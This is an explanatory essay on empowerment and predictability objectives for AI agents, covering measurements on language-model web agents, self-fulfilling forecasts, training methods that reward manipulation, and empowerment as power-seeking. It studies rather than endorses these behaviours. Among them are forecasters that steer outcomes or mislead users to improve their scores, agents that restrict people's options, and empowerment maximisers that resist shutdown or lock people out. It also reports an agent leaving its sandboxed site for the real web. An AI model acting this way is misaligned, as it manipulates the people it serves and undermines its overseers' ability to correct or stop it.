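Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, tested whether effective empowerment could serve as a measure of capability for language models that act, for example by browsing websites. Their program, EELMA, works from records of what the agents saw and did:

1. An encoder turns each page and action into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that two descriptions of the same situation get similar numbers.
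2. A network learns to pick out a page that the agent really reached later from a batch of other pages, given only the current page.
3. It also learns to do this given both the current page and the agent's action.
4. The program subtracts the score without the action from the score with it and averages the differences.

If the agent later reaches a certain page 5% of the time overall, but 20% of the time after clicking a particular link, then each case where it clicks the link and later reaches the page counts as log₂(20/5), or 2 bits, in the average. The agents had tasks to complete, but EELMA used no information about goals or rewards.

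Song and colleagues first checked the method on two text games in which they could also calculate empowerment by counting. In one, the player moves around a grid with boxes. The other is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods. The rank correlation between the estimates and the counted values for individual states was between 0.80 and 0.94, where 1 means the order is identical. When they reworded the descriptions of the grid in many ways, the estimate averaged 0.155 bits, close to the true 0.134. In the Tower of Hanoi, rewording reduced the average estimate to 0.025 bits, although the true value was 0.295. Asking a language model to judge empowerment worked much worse, giving values 10 to 25 times too high.

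The games also provide the best evidence that the score can measure the agent. When Song and colleagues removed the instruction to reason step by step before acting, empowerment fell from 0.19 bits to 0.01 on the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 in the Tower of Hanoi. The games were the same, so the change must have come from how the agents played. Across changes like this, including different models and longer memories, empowerment correlated strongly with average reward.

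Song and colleagues next compared GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B on WebArena, which contains working copies of four kinds of website. On three of the sites, the rank correlation between empowerment and reward ranged from 0.83 to 0.94. The shopping site showed no clear relationship, perhaps because its tasks required the agents to reason about prices as well as find the right pages.

All four models face the same pages and have the same actions on a given site, so differences in their scores must come from the models or from errors in the estimates. A measure of capability needs this kind of comparison. But four models can be ranked in only 24 orders, so even a perfect match between their rankings by influence and by success would happen by chance about 4% of the time. The correlation also doesn't show that greater influence causes success, because a model that writes valid commands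 will both affect the pages more and complete more tasks.

The reward in these comparisons was worth less the longer an agent took. The ranking looks different if it only matters whether the agent completed the task:

| Site | Success, GPT-4o | Success, o3 | Empowerment, GPT-4o | Empowerment, o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab (software projects) | 14% | 12% | 0.51 bits | 0.38 bits |
| Reddit (forum) | 14% | 17% | 0.71 bits | 0.39 bits |
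| Shopping | 13% | 15% | 0.69 bits | 0.55 bits |
| Shop administration | 15% | 17% | 0.46 bits | 0.36 bits |

GPT-4o had higher empowerment on every site, but o3 had a higher success rate on three of the four. In total, o3 completed 99 of 655 tasks and GPT-4o completed 92, so they were about equally successful. GPT-4o usually finished in fewer steps, and its higher empowerment seems to reflect this difference in speed.

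Comparing scores across sites works much less well. When Song and colleagues combined all 16 pairs of model and site, the correlation fell to 0.39, which could easily be chance with so few pairs. GPT-4o-mini had 0.42 bits on Reddit, more than o3's 0.36 bits in shop administration, but earned a quarter as much reward. This difference may come more from the sites than from the models. Still, 0.39 was higher than the correlations for simpler measures, such as 0.16 for the variety of pages visited.

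Some agents also scored well by influencing things that didn't matter. In 40% of its Reddit runs, Qwen left the copy for outside websites, including the real Reddit, which raised its empowerment without helping with its tasks. Song and colleagues also compared three sizes of Qwen model in τ-bench, a test of customer service with software tools. Empowerment and reward both increased with size on airline tasks, but on retail tasks, where the models passed only 3% to 7% of the time, empowerment decreased with size. The smaller models invented many different invalid commands and got many different error messages back. As with the useless display in the lever room, the models controlled which message appeared but had no use for any of them.

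Song and colleagues also had GPT-4o find a username and password on one page and use them to log in to the shop's administration pages. It succeeded in 137 of 182 runs. Entering a valid password scored 0.21 bits on average, and entering an invalid one −0.15. The true value can't be negative, so the estimate for invalid passwords was off by at least 0.15 bits, more than the difference between GPT-4o and o3 on GitLab.

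The scores still differed clearly between valid and invalid passwords, and that difference could help someone monitoring an agent notice when the agent gains access to something important. But logging in gave GPT-4o more options without making it better at using them. Anyone comparing two agents by this score would have to give the password to both or to neither.

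## What an agent that maximised predictability would do to its surroundings

An evaluator can decide who gets the password, but an agent that maximises the predictability score has a reason to find the password itself and to change anything else in its surroundings that keeps the score low, which often includes other people.

Suppose a robot looks after a house where three people each choose one of four rooms at random to spend the evening in. Each choice carries 2 bits, so the robot faces 6 bits of uncertainty about where everyone will be. Studying their habits won't help, because the choices are random, but locking doors will. With two rooms locked, each person contributes at most 1 bit, so the total is at most 3 bits. With three locked, it is 0. Once the robot forecasts as well as the randomness in people's choices allows, it can reduce its uncertainty further only by removing their options.

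The best arrangement depends on which quantity the robot pursues:

| Objective | Arrangement that scores best |
|---|---|
| Low variety | Everyone is in the same room every evening |
| Low forecasting error | The same, or any fixed timetable |
| High predictive information | A fixed timetable that runs through all 64 arrangements |
| High empowerment | Everyone goes wherever the robot sends them |
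| Maximum occupancy with $\beta = 1$ | Everyone chooses freely |

Only the last objective, which rewards uncertainty, would lead a robot with keys to leave the people alone. Without keys, it would have no choice. The predictable agents that Jarne Ornia and colleagues trained gave up 5% of their reward to switch off moving obstacles, and their objective did not distinguish obstacles from people.

Making people predictable can be good for them. Traffic lights remove options from every driver, and most drivers are glad of it because the lights make their trips safer. But none of the first four objectives has a term for whether people get where they are going.

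### Narrow replies and absorption

Csaky describes a language agent that forces its user into a narrow protocol, restricting the user with menus as the robot does with locks. Suppose each passenger who contacts an airline's assistant wants one of 16 equally likely things. If passengers can type freely, the assistant starts with 4 bits of uncertainty about the request, and the passenger's message resolves all 4. If it offers two buttons, the reply provides at most 1 bit, so at least 3 bits of what the passenger wants remain unknown. If it offers only an "OK" button, it can predict every reply perfectly but learns nothing about what the passenger wants.

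In general, a reply can't provide more information than its entropy. So an assistant that can predict a passenger's reply with certainty either already knew what the passenger wanted or has stopped the passenger from saying it. Csaky suggests telling the two cases apart by varying the hidden facts and restricting what the agent can do. An assistant that understood its passengers would still predict their replies fairly well after losing control of the menu. He also recommends that designers ignore or penalise approval ratings that the agent can influence and that carry no information about what users want.

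Csaky's paper also examines a more dramatic hypothesis, that the pressure to predict drives an agent to absorb its environment. He proves a modest version first. If an agent can perfectly predict the final state $V$ from its memory $M$, then

$$I(Q;M) \ge I(Q;V)$$

where $Q$ is the original state. For the box of four lamps, an agent that leaves all of them alone and predicts the final pattern must hold 4 bits about the original one. An agent that turns two lamps off and leaves the other two needs only 2 bits, because overwriting has taken care of the rest.

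The stronger version also assumes that the agent and its environment share a fixed total number of bits, that anything belonging to the agent counts as memory it can write to and maintain, and that the boundary between the two can move. For example, an agent in a world of 1,000 bits might start with 10 and know nothing about the other 990. It would need 990 bits of memory to know their entire original state, which would leave only 10 bits outside it. If it instead overwrote all 990 bits and could send out 10 per step, it would need at least 99 steps.

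Csaky says that the theorem carries "no claim of physical inevitability", and its conclusion does depend on its assumptions. If the 990 bits came in identical pairs, 495 bits of memory would be enough. An agent that only has to predict whether it will rain can ignore nearly everything else about the world. Designers have a reason not to ask an agent to predict every detail, because the theorem shows what that would require.

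### Forecasts that change what they forecast

An agent can make its surroundings more predictable without restricting people's options if people act on what it says. Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) is about a forecasting system built to be as accurate as possible. In the story, as *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* recounts, stocks rise because the system says they will, and its answers nudge the world towards being easier to predict. John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, considers a system whose model of the world includes the Predict-O-Matic but doesn't identify it as the system itself. Such a system couldn't plan to use its influence, though training might still lead it to do so habitually.

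Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study forecasts of this kind mathematically. If a bank predicts that a borrower will probably default and therefore charges more interest, default becomes more likely. Let $\theta$ be the settings of a model, $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ the distribution of cases that results from using it, and $\ell$ its error on a case $Z$. Its performative risk is

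$$\text{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

Since $\theta$ appears twice, a model can lower its risk by fitting the cases better or by bringing about cases that are easier to fit. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if no other model would do better on the cases the first brings about, and performatively optimal if it has the lowest risk of any model.

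Their simplest example is a coin whose bias shifts towards the forecast, and the same formulas work for a loan. Suppose a borrower has a 60% chance of repaying if the bank forecasts 50%, and each extra percentage point in the forecast raises that chance by a quarter of a point because the bank offers better terms. A forecast of 63.3% is stable, since 63.3% of such borrowers then repay, and its average squared error is 0.2322. A forecast of 70% leads 65% to repay. This forecast is five points too high, but its average squared error is lower, at 0.2300, because an outcome with a 65% chance is easier to predict than one with a 63.3% chance.

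Here the exaggeration helps the borrower, but it needn't. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, which readers are more likely to start if they expect one. If the announced probability is $p$, the real one is $p - \frac{3}{2}(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9)$. Some forecasts and their average squared errors are:

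| Announced chance of a run | Actual chance | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

An AI scored on its forecast of a bank run gets its best score by announcing that a run is certain. That announcement nearly always destroys the bank, which an accurate forecast of 10% would probably have saved. A logarithmic score penalises false certainty more heavily, but the best announcement would still be about 97%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every scoring rule that rewards honesty in ordinary forecasting can reward inaccuracy when forecasts influence the outcome. For yes-or-no questions, they can design rules that make the best forecast almost accurate if that influence is bounded. This is impossible for questions with three or more outcomes. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*,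 Chan (2022) adds audits that can reveal misreporting and finds a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation.

An AI required to forecast accurately could still choose between 10%, 60% and 90%, because each forecast would come true once announced. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) likewise constructs predictors that shape events and still produce forecasts computationally indistinguishable from the outcomes. Checking an AI's forecasts against events therefore wouldn't show whether it had picked the future that suited it.

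Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects to asking the AI how likely a bank run would be if nobody read the answer, because somebody will read it and the answer would describe the wrong world. He proposes that the AI report a range set by a fixed rule, so that it has no choice of answer. Under a mild assumption about how people react, the range runs from the probability with no forecast to the value that repeated questioning would settle on. If these were 30% and 10%, the range would be 10% to 30%. The forecast would still influence people, which Heitzig considers the point of asking. The range leaves out the self-fulfilling panic at 90%. His variant that includes every self-fulfilling value would run from 10% to 90%, which favours none of them but is too wide to be much use to a depositor.

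Another approach is to ask for a forecast under each possible action, so that the user's reaction is an explicit condition of each forecast. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) uses an example from earlier work to show how this can fail. One action has a 50% chance of giving the user what they want, and another has a 25% chance. An honest adviser leads the user to the first action and has an average surprise of 1 bit. If the adviser says the first action has a 20% chance, the user picks the second, and the adviser's average surprise falls to 0.81 bits. The false forecast halves the user's chance of success, and it goes untested because the user never takes the first action.

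### Which training methods create the incentive

The better score an agent could get by manipulating its surroundings matters only if training can find that strategy. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built two small tests to see which training methods find it.

In the first test, a program repeatedly predicts two random numbers that average 0, so the right prediction for both is 0. If it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying on the next step. With a variance of 1 for each number, predicting 0 for both gives a total squared error of 2 per step, while predicting slightly more than 0.5 for one of them reduces the total to just over 1.25. In the second test, a program plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more now but loses a full point on the next step.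 Krueger and colleagues set the program to value only the current step, so it should defect. If it cooperates, it is giving up reward now for later reward that it is supposed to ignore.

In both tests, programs trained by ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts a program to reduce its current error, almost never learned the trick. They often did when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which trains many programs side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. A program that happens to predict 0.6 makes its own later task easier, so it scores well and gets copied, even if no program understands why. These programs were far too simple to contain a model of themselves, so a failure to recognise itself wouldn't stop a system like the Predict-O-Matic from learning the trick.

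Larger populations and more frequent copying made failure more common. Programs failed partly because copying rewards results over several steps, but they also failed when copying happened after every step. A program that cooperates now probably cooperated a moment ago too, so cooperation is correlated with high scores. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, failed because of the same correlation even without copying. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time.

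To fix this, Krueger and colleagues rotated the programs through separate copies of the environment, so that each program's investment benefited another. This brought failures close to the level of ordinary training, though with 10 programs and copying at every step, up to 20% of moves were still cooperative.

They then simulated a news site that predicts which article each user will click. Showing an article increases interest in its topic, and users who dislike what they see come back less often. The audience shifted under every training method, usually until only one type of user remained. Population-based training made predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests and the audience faster. At equal accuracy, it caused more change than ordinary training only above 60%, which suggests that weak predictors can't improve their accuracy by changing users or the audience.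 Rotation didn't help here. The simulation shows how a real site could go wrong, but its designers chose how strongly articles affect people.

Retraining a model on the latest data is safer in that it doesn't favour outcomes that are easier to predict. In the loan example, the forecast would go from 50% to 60%, 62.5% and 63.1%, and settle at the accurate 63.3% instead of the better-scoring 70%. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges like this when the error function is well behaved and small changes in the model have small effects on the world. Oesterheld and colleagues find that repeated gradient descent, no-regret learning and prediction markets also end at or near self-consistent forecasts. But retraining can still cause a run in the bank example, where it ends at 10% if it starts just below 60% and at 90% if it starts just above.

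Hudson deliberately trained predictors to take account of their own influence. Each advised a simulated user choosing among eight actions with eight possible outcomes. The predictors became more accurate about the actions the user chose, but after an early improvement their accuracy over all actions fell sharply, and the user's results stopped improving. Hudson's solution is to score each of two predictors on its own accuracy minus the other's. Steering the user to an easily predicted action then helps both equally, so neither score improves. Predictors trained this way kept improving, and so did the user's results. The method also removed manipulation from predictors that had already learned it, faster than training that ignored their influence. The proofs assume that every predictor knows the true probabilities, and the experiments used only this toy problem.

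Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) aim to avoid the incentive altogether in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. In their design, training depends only on a fixed dataset and starting assumptions, and what happens after people use a forecast never affects the predictor or the choice of its successors. They argue that a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, that few possible predictors do this, and that nothing in the training favours those few. Under assumptions about the last two points, they prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor.

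The proof doesn't cover honest mistakes, misuse or a larger system that uses the predictor to pursue goals. Its measure of harm is based on what one could infer from the data, which may not contain evidence of the relevant danger. The condition about successors could also be hard to meet, because a company that released several predictors and kept the most accurate one would be doing population-based training by hand.

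### Whether maximising empowerment is power-seeking

Forecasts affect the world through people's reactions to them, whereas an agent that maximises empowerment seeks influence directly. Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) claim more broadly, in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, that an ideal reward-maximising agent also maximises empowerment and therefore seeks power for its own sake.

Their argument concerns Self-AIXI, a version of Hutter's AIXI that predicts its own actions instead of searching through every possible plan. Its prediction, $\zeta$, is a mixture of policies, weighted by how well each has predicted what the agent did. Hayashi and Takahashi add a penalty, with weight $\lambda$, for the divergence between the best policy, $\pi^*$, and this mixture. They then show that

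$$\text{variational empowerment} = \mathfrak{E} - \mathbb{E}\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*_i \,\|\, \zeta_i)$$

where the sum covers the steps up to the horizon. As the agent learns, the divergence shrinks to 0 and variational empowerment rises, which they interpret as the agent maximising its empowerment.

However, the divergence measures only the gap between an estimate and $\mathfrak{E}$. An agent in a cell where it can reach two corners has an empowerment of 1 bit. If the divergence is 0.3 bits, its variational empowerment is 0.7 bits. Learning raises this to 1 bit, but the agent is still in the same cell and can reach only the same two corners. To seek power, it would have to raise $\mathfrak{E}$ itself, for example by leaving the cell, and shrinking the divergence gives it no reason to. The original Self-AIXI lacks the penalty, since it corresponds to $\lambda = 0$. Hayashi and Takahashi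 also assume unlimited computing power and report no experiments.

Their narrower point does not depend on Self-AIXI. If two regions offer the same reward, an agent that maximises only reward may be indifferent between them, but one that also maximises empowerment will choose the region where it has more control. An agent has no empowerment once it is switched off, so an empowerment maximiser has a reason to prevent shutdown. It also has a reason to keep people away from whatever it controls. For example, if its levers work only three times in four because someone else keeps pulling them, shutting that person out raises its empowerment from 0.79 bits to 2 bits.

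This is power-seeking in the ordinary sense, although it isn't always at someone's expense. Learning a language, for example, gives an agent more options without taking any from others. Conflict arises over things that two parties both want to control, and a more capable agent would probably find more of them.

### Empowering people instead

A counter-proposal keeps the formula but uses people's actions instead of the AI's. Its supporters argue that people disagree about what they ultimately want, but nearly all of them can use health, money, knowledge and time. An AI that increased people's ability to affect their future would therefore help them without needing a detailed account of their values. It would also have a reason to keep people alive, because they can't affect the future after they die.

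*Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) tested assistants that tried to increase another agent's options without knowing its goal. In a grid world, an assistant opened a door for the other agent and, if it planned far enough ahead, moved aside to let it reach a reward at the end of a tunnel. When the assistant planned less far ahead, it blocked the tunnel, because the other agent would have had few moves inside. In a game of tag, assistants that protected the other agent's options did better than assistants trained directly for the task.

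*Assistance via Empowerment* (2020) found a similar problem in a game where a person lands a spacecraft with help from a program. When the program gave too much weight to the person's empowerment, it overrode the pilot and hovered, since a craft in the air has more options than one that has landed. Supporters reply that the program's horizon was too short. A hovering craft eventually runs out of fuel and crashes, so landing preserves more options in the long run. A longer horizon would fix this case but create another problem. An assistant that looked decades ahead would object to spending on holidays, because the money could buy more options later. Some supporters would use people's learned preferences for the near future and empowerment for the distant future, but the assistant would still have to learn some of what people want, which empowerment was supposed to make unnecessary.

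People also give up options on purpose. A protester who chains herself to a tree wants to be unable to leave. An assistant that valued only her empowerment would cut the chain, or persuade her to stop caring about trees. Supporters of this objective answer that a very capable AI could gather resources for her more easily than it could change her values. They may be right, but then the AI would leave her values alone only as long as changing them was harder than gathering resources.

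The board of useless switches that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe is a harder case, because a longer horizon can make an assistant favour the board over a person's goals even more strongly.

The outcome also depends on whose empowerment counts. Suppose Ann and Ben share a heating control with eight settings. If Ann alone can use it, she has 3 bits of empowerment over the temperature. If Ben sometimes changes the setting after her, she has less. An assistant that maximised only Ann's empowerment would have the same reason to lock Ben out as the robot had to lock the doors. Maximising the sum of their empowerment wouldn't determine who should have the control, because the total is 3 bits a day whether Ann always has it or they take turns.
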